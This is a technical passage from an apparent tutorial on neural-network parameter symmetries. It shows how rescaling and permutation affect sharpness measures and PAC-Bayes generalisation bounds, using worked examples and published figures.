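A rescaling replaces θ by Dθ, where D is diagonal. Its entries are c for a neuron's incoming weights and bias, and 1/c for its outgoing weights. The Hessian becomes

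H(Dθ) = D⁻¹ H(θ) D⁻¹

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The curvature falls by a factor of c² along each incoming weight and rises by the same factor along each outgoing weight, so a ball in weight space becomes an ellipsoid.

Other activations besides ReLU have this symmetry. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) covers any activation with σ(ct) = cᵖσ(t), where the outgoing weights have to be divided by cᵖ instead of c. Batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's output over a batch of examples, creates a simpler symmetry, in which multiplying the incoming weights by c does not affect the output and the outgoing weights can stay the same.

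### One function with many sharpnesses

Take a network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = a ReLU(wx), with a and w both positive, and a single training example with input 1 and target 1. The loss is

L = ½(aw − 1)²

Every point with aw = 1 is a perfect solution, and all these solutions compute the same function. The Hessian at each point has diagonal entries w² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 1. Its determinant is a²w² − 1 = 0, so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + w².

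The sharpness is 2 at a = 1, w = 1 and about 100 at a = 0.1, w = 10. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 on both weights raises the average loss to 0.010 at the first solution and to 0.50 at the second, which is the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

The solutions form the curve aw = 1, and the zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction tangent to it. A Gaussian can stretch along this tangent but cannot bend with the curve. Moving a distance of 1 along the tangent from (1, 1) leads to a = 1.707, w = 0.293, where the loss is 0.125. The solution with the same a has w = 0.586. Even a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix therefore covers only a short stretch of the curve, and one with a diagonal covariance matrix covers less, because the tangent at (1, 1) is at 45 degrees to both axes.

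### The argument that sharp minima can generalise

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, built a general argument from this symmetry. They multiply one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number and divide the next layer by it, and show what happens to the usual definitions of flatness:

- **Hessian.** Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has a rescaled copy whose largest eigenvalue exceeds any number one cares to name, and the same goes for the trace. In a deep network, many eigenvalues can grow at once. If the Hessian has rank r, at least r minus the number of weights in the smallest layer can become arbitrarily large.
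- **Volume.** The connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within a given tolerance has infinite volume. In the one-neuron example it is a strip around the curve aw = 1, which never ends. By this definition all minima are equally flat.
- **Worst loss in a ball.** Shrinking the first layer until its length equals the ball's radius brings a point with no first layer at all inside the ball. There the network's output is constant, so the worst loss is high.

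If one network generalises better than another, its weights can be rescaled to make it sharper than the other without changing how well it generalises. Flatness of this kind therefore cannot by itself explain generalisation. Dinh and colleagues did not find a similar problem with one variant of the measure, which uses the worst loss within a random subspace.

They trace the problem to the older description-length argument. Flatness depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas KL divergence does not, as long as P and Q are transformed together.

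### What the PAC-Bayes bound adds

The argument of Dinh and colleagues does not contradict the PAC-Bayes theorem. The bound holds for every posterior Q, so it is valid at every rescaled copy of the network. It can be much looser at some copies than at others, and the user is free to choose one where it is tighter.

The bound also includes the distance from the prior, which matters more than the sharpness in the one-neuron example. The prior here is centred at the origin with variance 1, and the loss is multiplied by b m = 100. With the best variance for each weight, a direction with curvature h adds ½ ln(1 + 100h) nats to the objective.

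| | a = 1, w = 1 | a = 0.1, w = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100 |
| Width of Q (nats) | 4.62 | 4.95 |
| Distance from the prior (nats) | 1.0 | 50.0 |

The second solution is 50 times sharper, but this adds only a third of a nat, because Q has to be narrow along a but can be wide along w. The other 49 nats come from the distance. If both weights shared a single variance, Q would have to be narrow along both, and sharpness would matter more.

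Another reply is that training may never reach the very sharp copies. Near a minimum, gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only if η times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most 2. With η = 0.1, that eigenvalue can be at most 20, so gradient descent would move away from the solution with sharpness 100.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proves a version of this with the symmetries removed. The paper treats all equivalent weight settings as one point in a smaller space, called the quotient, and measures flatness by the trace of the Hessian on that space. If SGD with batch size B and learning rate η is stable at a solution that fits the data exactly, this trace is at most 2B/η. Under further assumptions, a small trace limits how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input, which gives a generalisation bound. In a test of 27 combinations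 of learning rate and batch size, 11 were stable, and the trace was within the 2B/η limit for all 11.

The theorem concerns SGD steps taken in the quotient space, under a metric that the user has to choose. Ordinary SGD updates the raw weights, and its stability depends on how they are scaled.

### A scale-invariant bound in detail

One can also normalise the measure itself, usually with adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, changing a by a fraction u and w by a fraction v gives the same loss from any solution, ½((1 + u)(1 + v) − 1)².

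Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel*, extend this idea to a whole PAC-Bayes bound. They note that some earlier work had normalised the sharpness but left other scale-dependent terms in the bound. Their construction has five steps:

1. Split the data in two. Train the network on the larger part to get weights θ*.
2. Describe every nearby network by its relative changes u, so that weight i becomes θ*ᵢ(1 + uᵢ).
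3. Let the prior P be a Gaussian over u with mean zero and variance λ. In terms of the weights, its standard deviation is √λ |θ*ᵢ|, so large weights get a wide prior and small ones a narrow prior.
4. Replace the network by its linear approximation in u, and fit u by Bayesian linear regression. This gives a Gaussian Q with covariance (I/λ + JᵀJ/σ²)⁻¹. J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to u, and σ² is the assumed noise in the targets.
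5. Compute the bound on the smaller part of the data, which played no role in choosing θ*.

The invariance comes from J. By the chain rule, each entry is the derivative with respect to a weight, multiplied by that weight. Rescaling multiplies the weight by c and divides the derivative by c, so the product stays the same. In the one-neuron example, the derivatives of aw with respect to a and w are w and a, so both entries of J equal aw, which is 1 at every solution.

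The matrix JJᵀ is the connectivity tangent kernel. Each of its eigenvalues κ adds ½(β − ln β − 1) to the KL divergence, where β = 1/(1 + λκ/σ²). Directions with κ = 0 add nothing. Kim and colleagues also use the kernel's trace as a measure that takes little compute, and call it connectivity sharpness. In the example, the trace is 2 everywhere.

A ResNet-18 was trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the bound was computed on the other 5,000. The weights before the batch normalisation layers were then multiplied by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Across these scales, the bound stayed between 9.07% and 9.18%, with a test error of about 4.6%, and the trace stayed between 14,515 and 14,518. A version of the bound with ordinary perturbations was very sensitive to the scale. On CIFAR-100, the bound was about 28.6% and the test error about 22.5%.

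As with other pretrained priors, the KL divergence is small, at 19 nats on CIFAR-10. The printed figures imply that Q has an error of about 4.0% on the 5,000 images. Inverting the binary kl divergence instead of using its square-root approximation would lower the bound from 9.1% to about 6.3%.

These figures are estimates of a bound, not guarantees, because they omit two corrections, neither of which affects the invariance. The first is for tuning the prior's variance on the same 5,000 images. The second is for using only eight draws from Q, and a rigorous correction (Hoeffding's inequality with a failure probability of 1%) would add more than 50 percentage points.

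### Choosing one scaling before measuring

Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, instead work with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian centred on the solution. The Gaussian's precision is the curvature plus the prior's precision. They then use empirical Bayes to set the prior's precision to the value that maximises the evidence, an estimate of the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. Like the PAC-Bayes objective, the log evidence contains a fit term, a log-determinant of the curvature and the squared length of the weights.

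For the one-neuron network with noise variance 1, their formula gives a best prior precision of 0.41 at a = 1, w = 1 and 0.010 at a = 0.1, w = 10. Both settings compute the same function, but the prior precisions differ by a factor of 41, so the uncertainty estimates differ too.

Their solution is to move the network to a standard scaling before fitting anything. For each hidden neuron, let s be the length of its vector of incoming weights (with the bias) and t the length of its vector of outgoing weights. The algorithm multiplies the incoming weights by

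c = t^γ / s^(1−γ)

and divides the outgoing weights by c. With γ = ½ this makes s and t equal, with γ = 0 it sets s to 1, and with γ = 1 it sets t to 1. Changing one neuron affects its neighbours in the adjacent layers, so the algorithm sweeps through the network until the factors settle. It always converged within 200 sweeps in their experiments, though a proof exists only for γ = ½. In the example, every solution ends up at (1, 1).

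Pal and Rai tested this on a network with two hidden layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They made 20 copies of it, drawing ln c for each neuron from a standard Gaussian.

| | Standard method | After standardising the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range of the log evidence (nats) | 34,700 | below 0.02 |
| Largest ÷ smallest prior precision | 4.14 | 1.00 |
| Largest change in a predicted probability | 0.26 | about 0.000001 |

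How the weights are scaled can change which model ranks higher. On CIFAR-10, the standardised evidence is 12,400 nats higher for a network of width 64 than for one of width 128. When Pal and Rai rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one mildly, the standard method ranked the wider one higher in all 400 comparisons. These rescalings are much more extreme than training usually produces. For three ResNets on CIFAR-100, where they rescaled only the last layer, the trained weights were already close to the standard scaling.

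A prior precision that maximises the evidence depends on the training data, so it cannot be used directly in a PAC-Bayes bound, but the standard scaling can. One can fix γ and a prior centred at the origin in advance, move the trained network to the standard scaling, and centre Q on the result. The prior remains independent of the data, and the bound no longer depends on which scaling training produced. If the prior is centred at the initialisation instead, moving to the standard scaling could take the network further from the initialisation, so it is better to search for the rescaling that minimises the KL divergence, as Rouchouse and colleagues do.

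### Further symmetries in transformers and classifiers

A flatness measure can pass a rescaling test and still change under other symmetries. In a transformer, attention depends on some pairs of weight matrices G and H only through the product GHᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing G by GA⁻¹ and H by HAᵀ leaves this product unchanged. Rescaling is the special case where A is diagonal.

Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, calculate that in a single attention layer whose matrices are all d × d, this symmetry makes half of the 4d² weights redundant. Adaptive sharpness handles only the diagonal case, so they propose geodesic sharpness, which considers only perturbations that change the function, measures their size consistently across equivalent weight settings, and follows curved paths instead of straight lines. They approximate these paths to second order; a first-order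 approximation gives adaptive sharpness. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, study the geometry that remains after removing these symmetries from each attention head.

Classifiers have another symmetry, which *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines. Adding the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix changes all the class scores by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but a common proxy for flatness changes. The paper proposes taking the proxy's smallest value over all such shifts. The ordinary Hessian doesn't have this problem, because a shift moves the weights without rescaling them. Measures that perturb weights in proportion to their size can have it.

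*Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) proposes a measure of how unevenly the curvature is distributed. The measure is the negative Rényi entropy of one layer's Hessian eigenvalues, after dividing them by their sum. Rescaling the whole layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Rescaling its neurons by different factors can change the measure, so it is invariant to only part of the rescaling symmetry.

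### How well sharpness predicts generalisation

Much of the evidence for sharpness measures comes from experiments that train many networks and check whether the sharper ones generalise worse. According to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), a large 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures, and the sharpness measures performed best. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) found a strong positive correlation between sharpness and validation loss on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

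Kim and colleagues trained 243 networks on CIFAR-10, with three values each for depth, width, learning rate, weight decay and batch size. They measured the agreement using Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Connectivity sharpness had a τ of 0.84, so it ordered about 92% of pairs correctly. The trace of the Hessian had a τ of 0.71.

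The two measures differed most when only weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, was varied. In that case τ was −0.03 for the Hessian trace and 0.74 for connectivity sharpness. One would expect this if weight decay partly just rescales the network, which makes the raw Hessian larger without making the network worse.

Results differ for larger and more varied networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested sharpness measures that correct for rescaling, mostly on transformers. Sharpness correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. In several cases, the sharper networks did better on data that came from a different source than the training data.

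Da Silva and colleagues asked whether the remaining symmetries were to blame. They compared adaptive and geodesic sharpness on three collections of networks:

- 50 diagonal linear networks, which are very simple models, trained on a synthetic regression task
- 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet with random training settings
- 35 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another

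In the table, a positive τ means that sharper networks generalise worse. Geodesic sharpness has two values because da Silva and colleagues tried two ways of measuring distance.

| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Newly proposed measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 243 CIFAR-10 networks (Kim and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 35 BERT models | 0.06 | 0.28, 0.38 |
| 72 CLIP models | −0.41 | −0.71, −0.70 |
| 50 diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83, −0.86 |

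Removing more symmetries made every correlation stronger, but the correlations still differed in sign. Among the CLIP models, the sharpest generalised best. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is of limited use for prediction until someone can explain the sign.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) offer a partial explanation in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers on data sets of small images, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima. Rescaling whole layers does not change two of their three flatness measures, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness.

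The regularised networks often ended at sharper minima than the plain ones, and they often generalised better and gave better-calibrated probabilities. This was true even of networks trained with SAM. Flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps among those trained without regularisation, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM, so the correlation depends on which networks one pools. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects how precisely the network has to draw its decision boundaries. In a synthetic task, bringing the classes closer together made the solutions sharper even though they still generalised perfectly.

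Some recent work defends modified measures of flatness. Zhang and colleagues report that Rényi sharpness correlates strongly and consistently with generalisation. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, use a soft rank of the Hessian, which is roughly the number of directions with appreciable curvature. They prove that it captures the expected generalisation gap when the network's probabilities are calibrated and some further conditions hold. They also find it reliable for uncalibrated networks that are not overconfident. The PAC-Bayes objective also depends mainly on such a count.

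On this evidence, sharpness is a reasonable way to rank networks trained on the same data with similar methods, but a poor way to compare different training methods. Low sharpness also does not guarantee good generalisation. A PAC-Bayes bound holds whether or not sharpness correlates with generalisation, because its guarantee comes from the theorem.

### A test to run: permute, rescale, recompute

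The following test takes a few lines of code and works for any flatness measure.

1. Choose a fixed batch of inputs. Record the network's outputs and the flatness measure, using double precision.
2. Shuffle the neurons of every hidden layer, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights. Check that the outputs are the same up to rounding, then recompute the measure.
3. Go back to the original network. For every hidden ReLU neuron, draw ln c from a standard Gaussian, multiply the incoming weights and bias by c, and divide the outgoing weights by c. Check the outputs again and recompute.
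4. Repeat step 3 about 20 times. Compare the spread of the results with the differences between the networks that the measure is supposed to rank.

Shuffling the trained weights in step 2 should not change the measure beyond sampling noise. If a Hessian or ball-based measure changes by more than that, there is a bug. A full bound with its prior at the initialisation is an exception, because shuffling changes the distance between the trained weights and the unshuffled initialisation.

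Step 3 should greatly change the raw Hessian. In a network with one hidden layer, it multiplies the trace by e² ≈ 7.4 on average, excluding the output biases. The test can also include a random invertible matrix A in each attention head for a transformer, and a random shift of the last layer's rows for a classifier.

If the spread in step 4 is as large as the differences between networks, the ranking means little. Moving every network to the standard scaling with γ = ½ before measuring removes the dependence on neuron scale.

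## Counting the equivalent copies and their share of the bound

Part of the KL divergence in a flatness-based bound comes from specifying one equivalent copy out of many. The maximum size of this part depends on the number of copies.

### How many copies there are

A fully connected network with hidden layers of widths d₁, …, d_k has up to

d₁! × d₂! × … × d_k!

copies. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of this number. Stirling's formula, ln n! ≈ n ln n − n + ½ ln(2πn), gives it to within 0.01 for ten or more neurons.

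| Neurons in the layer | Orderings | ln n! (nats) | With sign flips (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 15.10 | 22.04 |
| 100 | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 363.7 | 433.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ | 5,912 | 6,605 |

The last column applies to odd activation functions, where σ(−t) = −σ(t). *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) lists tanh as an activation that allows sign flips and permutations but no rescaling. Each neuron's signs can flip independently, so a layer of n tanh neurons has 2ⁿ n! equivalent versions, which adds n ln 2 nats. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves that a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons has no other equivalent versions.

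Redundant neurons reduce the number of distinct copies. If two neurons have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, swapping them changes nothing, so the number of distinct copies halves. With m identical neurons, it falls by a factor of m!. Dead neurons, which output zero for every input, reduce the count only if their weights are also identical, for instance because weight decay has shrunk them all to zero. If 60 of 100 neurons are identical, there are 100!/60! distinct copies, and the logarithm of the count falls from 363.7 to 175.1.

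If two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so that sum can be divided between them in any way. Redundancy therefore gives a network a continuum of equivalent weight settings that are not permutations, although it reduces the number of permuted copies.

ReLU networks always have such a continuum because of rescaling. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, study symmetries that are quasianalytic (a strong form of smoothness) maps of the whole weight space. They prove that permutation and rescaling are the only such symmetries in fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks. An individual network can still have other equivalent weight settings, for example when it has redundant neurons.

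### Channels, attention heads and residual connections

A convolutional layer slides each filter over the image and collects the results in a channel. Deng and colleagues describe the layer by one weight matrix for each position in the filter window. Reordering the channels must rearrange all these matrices in the same way, so channels move as whole units. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 outputs but only 64! orderings, a count whose logarithm is 205 nats.

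Attention heads can also be permuted as whole units without changing the layer's output, which is a sum with one term per head (*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, 2026). A layer with h heads therefore has h! equivalent orderings. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), these permutations and the invertible-matrix symmetries described earlier account for every equivalence outside a negligible set of weights. The matrices vary continuously, so they do not add to the count. Some positional encodings, such as RoPE, restrict which matrices are allowed.

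Residual connections lower the count because they add a layer's input to its output, which requires both to list their coordinates in the same order. All layers that write to the same residual stream must therefore share one permutation. For example, a network with an input layer followed by five blocks of two layers, each 64 neurons wide, has 11 hidden layers. Without residual connections, they can all be ordered independently, which gives 2,257 nats. If a residual connection runs around each block, the first layer of each block keeps its own permutation, but the input layer and the five block outputs share one. That leaves six permutations and 1,231 nats.

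In a transformer, the hidden neurons inside each feedforward block can be permuted freely despite the residual connection and the normalisation, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) shows. Permuting the coordinates of the residual stream requires changing a block's input and weights together. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) works out this transformation for blocks that normalise before each sublayer. The embedding and output matrices must change to match. The following table gives the number of equivalent copies for a transformer with 12 blocks, each with 12 heads and 3,072 hidden neurons, and a residual stream of width 768.

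| What the permutation reorders | Orderings | Nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden neurons in the feedforward blocks | (3,072!)¹² | 259,216 |
| Attention heads | (12!)¹² | 240 |
| Coordinates of the residual stream | 768! | 4,339 |

### The count in a classical capacity bound

These numbers look enormous, but they are small compared with the number of weights. Deng and colleagues show this for the covering number, a classical measure of capacity. It is the number of functions needed so that every function the network can compute lies within a distance ε of at least one of them. For bounded weights, they prove that it is at most

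(C/G) · ε^−(S−H)

where S is the number of weights and biases, H the number of neurons that can be rescaled, G the number of permutations, and C a constant that depends on the architecture. Rescaling reduces the exponent, while permutation divides the whole expression by G. For networks with one hidden layer, they also prove a lower bound with the same factor 1/G when ε is small, so permutations cannot reduce the covering number by more than this, apart from the constant.

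A ReLU network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output has 78,601 weights and biases. At ε = 0.01, the logarithm of the covering number without symmetries is about 362,000 nats, leaving out the constant. Rescaling removes 461 nats and permutation removes 364, together about 0.2% of the total.

The share can be much larger in a PAC-Bayes bound, because directions in which Q matches the prior add nothing to the KL divergence.

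### The KL divergence of a mixture

Let Q̄ be the equal mixture of K posteriors Q₁, …, Q_K. To draw from Q̄, we pick k uniformly from 1 to K and then draw w from Q_k. The KL divergence of the mixture follows in three steps.

1. For each k, split the logarithm of the density ratio:

   ln(Q_k(w)/P(w)) = ln(Q_k(w)/Q̄(w)) + ln(Q̄(w)/P(w))

2. Average over k and w. The left-hand side becomes the average of KL(Q_k‖P). The last term becomes KL(Q̄‖P), because w has the distribution Q̄ when k is random.
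3. The remaining term is the average of KL(Q_k‖Q̄). This is the mutual information I(k; w), which measures how much w reveals about k.

Rearranging gives

KL(Q̄‖P) = average of KL(Q_k‖P) − I(k; w)

The mutual information equals ln K minus the average uncertainty about k once w is known, so it lies between 0 and ln K. It reaches ln K when the components do not overlap, because w then always determines k, and it is zero when all the components are the same. The identity holds for any prior and any components, including distributions around unrelated solutions.

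Hinton and van Camp's coding argument gives an intuition for the subtraction. The sender can use some of the random bits to choose which of the K components to draw from. If the components do not overlap, the receiver can tell from w which one the sender chose and recover those bits. They amount to ln K nats, which are subtracted from the description length.

### Applying the identity to permutations

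For permutations, the components are Q and all its permuted copies, and the mixture is the symmetrised posterior. Drawing from it amounts to drawing a network from Q and shuffling its neurons at random. The shuffle does not change the function, so the symmetrised posterior has the same training error and true error as Q.

If the prior is permutation-invariant, meaning that it gives all copies of a network the same density, then each permuted cloud has the same KL divergence as the original. The average in the identity is then just KL(Q‖P), so

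KL(symmetrised posterior‖P) = KL(Q‖P) − I(g; w)

where g is the random permutation. The saving I(g; w) is at most the logarithm of the number of copies.

A Gaussian prior centred at the origin, with one variance for all weights, is permutation-invariant. A Gaussian centred at a random initialisation is not, because permuting Q usually moves it further from that centre. The general identity still holds for this prior, but the average KL divergence is usually larger than KL(Q‖P), which offsets some or all of the saving.

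Gelberg and colleagues prove the invariant case for the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Variational inference maximises this objective, which is the expected log likelihood of the data minus KL(Q‖P). Symmetrising Q leaves the likelihood term unchanged and raises the ELBO by exactly I(g; w). The gain is zero only if Q is already permutation-invariant.

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, write the Bayesian posterior as a mixture in which every permutation has equal weight. When they trained 10,000 networks with two hidden neurons, the main cluster of solutions appeared twice, once for each ordering of the neurons. Rescaling fits this scheme less neatly, because rescaled versions of a network do not have equal weight. L2 regularisation, like a Gaussian prior, favours the versions with smaller parameters.

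### How large the saving can be

Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, call the difference between the two KL divergences the invariance gap. They show that it equals the KL divergence from the symmetrised posterior to Q, written KL(Q‖Q̄). This agrees with the mixture identity, because all the permuted clouds are equally far from the mixture, so the average of KL(Q_k‖Q̄) is the same as its value for Q itself. (One equation in the paper has the wrong sign for the difference between the two ELBOs. The symmetrised ELBO is the larger one.)

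The gap ranges from 0 to the logarithm of the number of permuted copies of Q. It is largest when the copies do not overlap, and it is 0 when Q equals a permutation-invariant prior, because the copies are then identical. If Q equals the prior for all the weights of 60 out of 100 neurons, shuffling those 60 does not change Q, so the gap is at most the 175.1 nats calculated above.

The two-neuron example shows both ends of the range. The centres of its two clouds are 2.83 apart, and the prior is the same as before.

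| Width s of each cloud | KL of one cloud (nats) | Saving I (nats) | KL of the mixture (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 5.99 | 0.693 | 5.30 |
| 0.1 | 4.62 | 0.693 | 3.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.687 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

At the widths that gave useful bounds, the clouds hardly overlap, and the saving equals ln 2 (0.693 nats) to three decimal places. For s = 0.05, this saving lowers the error bound from 11.3% to 10.7% with 100 training examples. At s = 1, a draw from the mixture often could have come from either cloud, and the saving falls to 0.5 nats.

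With more neurons, some copies can be much closer together than others. Swapping two neurons moves the weight vector by √2 times the distance between their weights, so swapping similar neurons produces a nearby copy. Gelberg and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, the distance to the nearest copy, relative to the length of the weight vector, shrinks towards zero as the layer gets wider. The full ln n! is therefore an upper limit that a wide layer may not reach.

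Continuous symmetries have no such limit, because they produce infinitely many copies. Kurle and colleagues show this with a linear model whose output is the average of K weights, so any change that preserves the average leaves the output the same. They use ten observations and scale the prior so that the output has the same prior variance for every K. They choose a diagonal Gaussian whose predictions match those of the exact Bayesian posterior.

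With K = 100, their formulas give this Gaussian a KL divergence of 208.1 nats, and the invariance gap accounts for 205.5 of them. The other 2.6 nats come from the average, the only quantity that affects predictions, and do not depend on K. The gap grows by 2.08 nats with each additional weight. Ordinary variational training can reduce the gap by moving Q back towards the prior, but this worsens the fit.

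### Choosing a function and choosing its weights

The linear model's KL divergence splits into one part for the output and another for the individual weights. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, show that every finite KL divergence between a posterior and a prior splits in this way. Let π_Q be the distribution over functions that results from drawing weights from Q and keeping only the function they compute, and define π_P in the same way. Then

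KL(Q‖P) = KL(π_Q‖π_P) + average of KL(Q(·|f)‖P(·|f))

The average is over functions f drawn from π_Q, and Q(·|f) is the distribution of the weights under Q, given that they compute f. The first term is the contribution from choosing a function, and the second is the contribution from choosing among the weight settings that compute it.

The smallest example has four weight settings. The first two compute function A and the last two compute function B. The prior gives each setting a probability of 0.25, while Q gives them 0.6, 0, 0.4 and 0 respectively.

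- **Choosing a function.** The prior gives A and B equal probability, and Q gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.020 nats.
- **Choosing the weights.** For each function, the prior is evenly divided between two settings, and Q puts everything on one of them. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

The total is 0.713 nats, and 97% of it has no effect on predictions. To remove that part, Honavar and colleagues keep Q's distribution over functions but use the prior's distribution over the settings that compute each function. This gives the probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The second term is then zero. It cannot be negative, so no posterior with the same distribution over functions has a smaller KL divergence.

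In the two-neuron network, the clouds with s = 0.05 and s = 0.1 stay almost entirely in the region where one weight is positive and the other negative. In that region, the function determines the weights up to a swap, so the symmetrised posterior attains the minimum to within a negligible error. At s = 0.1, the 4.62 nats consist of 3.92 for the function and 0.69 for the order of the neurons (these sum to 4.61 because of rounding).

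In a larger ReLU network, the minimum KL divergence can be lower than that of the permutation-symmetrised posterior. Averaging over permutations removes only the part of the divergence that comes from specifying the order of the neurons. The minimising posterior would also spread over rescaled versions of the weights and any other weight settings that compute the same function. Calculating its KL divergence would require the distribution over functions that the prior induces, which is intractable for realistic networks.

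For rescaling, Rouchouse and colleagues prove that merging all the rescaled versions gives a KL divergence no larger than that of the best single rescaling, which is itself no larger than the original. The best single rescaling therefore gives a computable upper limit on the merged divergence, and searching for it can capture some of the possible reduction without computing the merged distributions.

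The smaller KL divergence gives a valid bound without a new theorem, because the PAC-Bayes theorem applies to distributions over functions as well as over weights and already covers the symmetrised posterior as a choice of Q. Honavar and colleagues say their version is "not a new concentration inequality", and they derive the split from the standard chain rule for KL divergence. The split adds an exact account of how much of a given KL divergence is irrelevant to prediction. It applies only to weight settings that compute exactly the same function, not to those that compute very similar ones.

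Permutation symmetry in the network is different from symmetry in the data, such as a rotated photograph still showing the same object. Beck and Ochs (2026) derive separate bounds for data symmetries in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*.

### From nats to percentage points

If the prior is permutation-invariant and the copies are completely separate, a hidden layer of 100 neurons saves the full 363.7 nats. With 50,000 training examples, this lowers the right-hand side of the theorem by 0.0073.

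The effect on the error bound depends on how large the KL divergence was to begin with. The following table shows the effect for a training error of 3% and δ = 0.05, calculated by inverting the small kl exactly.

| KL divergence before (nats) | Bound before | Bound after | Reduction (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 5.7% | 3.8% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 6.6% | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 17.1% | 16.4% | 0.7 |

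The same 363.7 nats lower the bound more when it is already tight. The small kl changes slowly when the bound is close to the training error, so a given reduction in the right-hand side moves the bound further. For ten neurons, the 15.1 nats would lower the 7.7% bound by only about 0.05 percentage points.

The saving cannot exceed the original KL divergence, because the symmetrised posterior's KL divergence cannot be negative. With the pretrained priors described earlier, the original KL divergence is only a few nats, so the saving must be small.

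## Correcting a computed bound for the copies

Subtracting the logarithm of the number of copies from a computed KL divergence is valid only if the prior gives every copy the same density and the permuted weight distributions do not overlap. A Gaussian prior centred at zero meets the first condition if it also treats all neurons in a layer alike. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) points out that priors with different settings for different weights make the Bayesian posterior depend on the order of the neurons.

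### Subtracting the copies from the 2017 figures

The table uses the bounds of Dziugaite and Roy to show what goes wrong without this check. For each network trained on true labels, it subtracts the full logarithm of the number of copies from the KL divergence, then inverts the small kl as before. The subtractions are new calculations from the paper's published inputs.

| Network | KL (nats) | ln of number of copies | KL after subtraction | Published bound | Bound after subtraction |
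| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-600 | 5,144 | 3,242 | 1,902 | 0.161 | 0.095 |
| T-1200 | 5,977 | 7,313 | −1,336 | 0.179 | none |
| T-300² | 5,791 | 2,830 | 2,961 | 0.170 | 0.116 |
| T-600² | 6,534 | 6,485 | 49 | 0.186 | 0.038 |
| T-1200² | 8,558 | 14,625 | −6,067 | 0.223 | none |
| T-600³ | 7,861 | 9,727 | −1,866 | 0.201 | none |

After the subtraction, three of the six divergences are negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence. All six networks use the same kind of prior, so the subtraction is just as invalid for T-600 as for T-1200, even though the T-600 result looks like a large and believable improvement. The subtraction would also put the T-600² bound only half a percentage point above the randomised network's test error of 3.3%.

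The condition that fails for T-1200 is the prior's permutation invariance. With a permutation-invariant prior, the saving cannot exceed the original KL divergence, so a posterior with 1,200! separate copies must have a KL divergence of at least 7,313 nats from any such prior. The published value is 5,977 nats, so either the copies overlap or the prior gives some of them more probability than others. The prior does, because it is centred on the random initialisation w₀.

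### How strongly the initialisation favours one order

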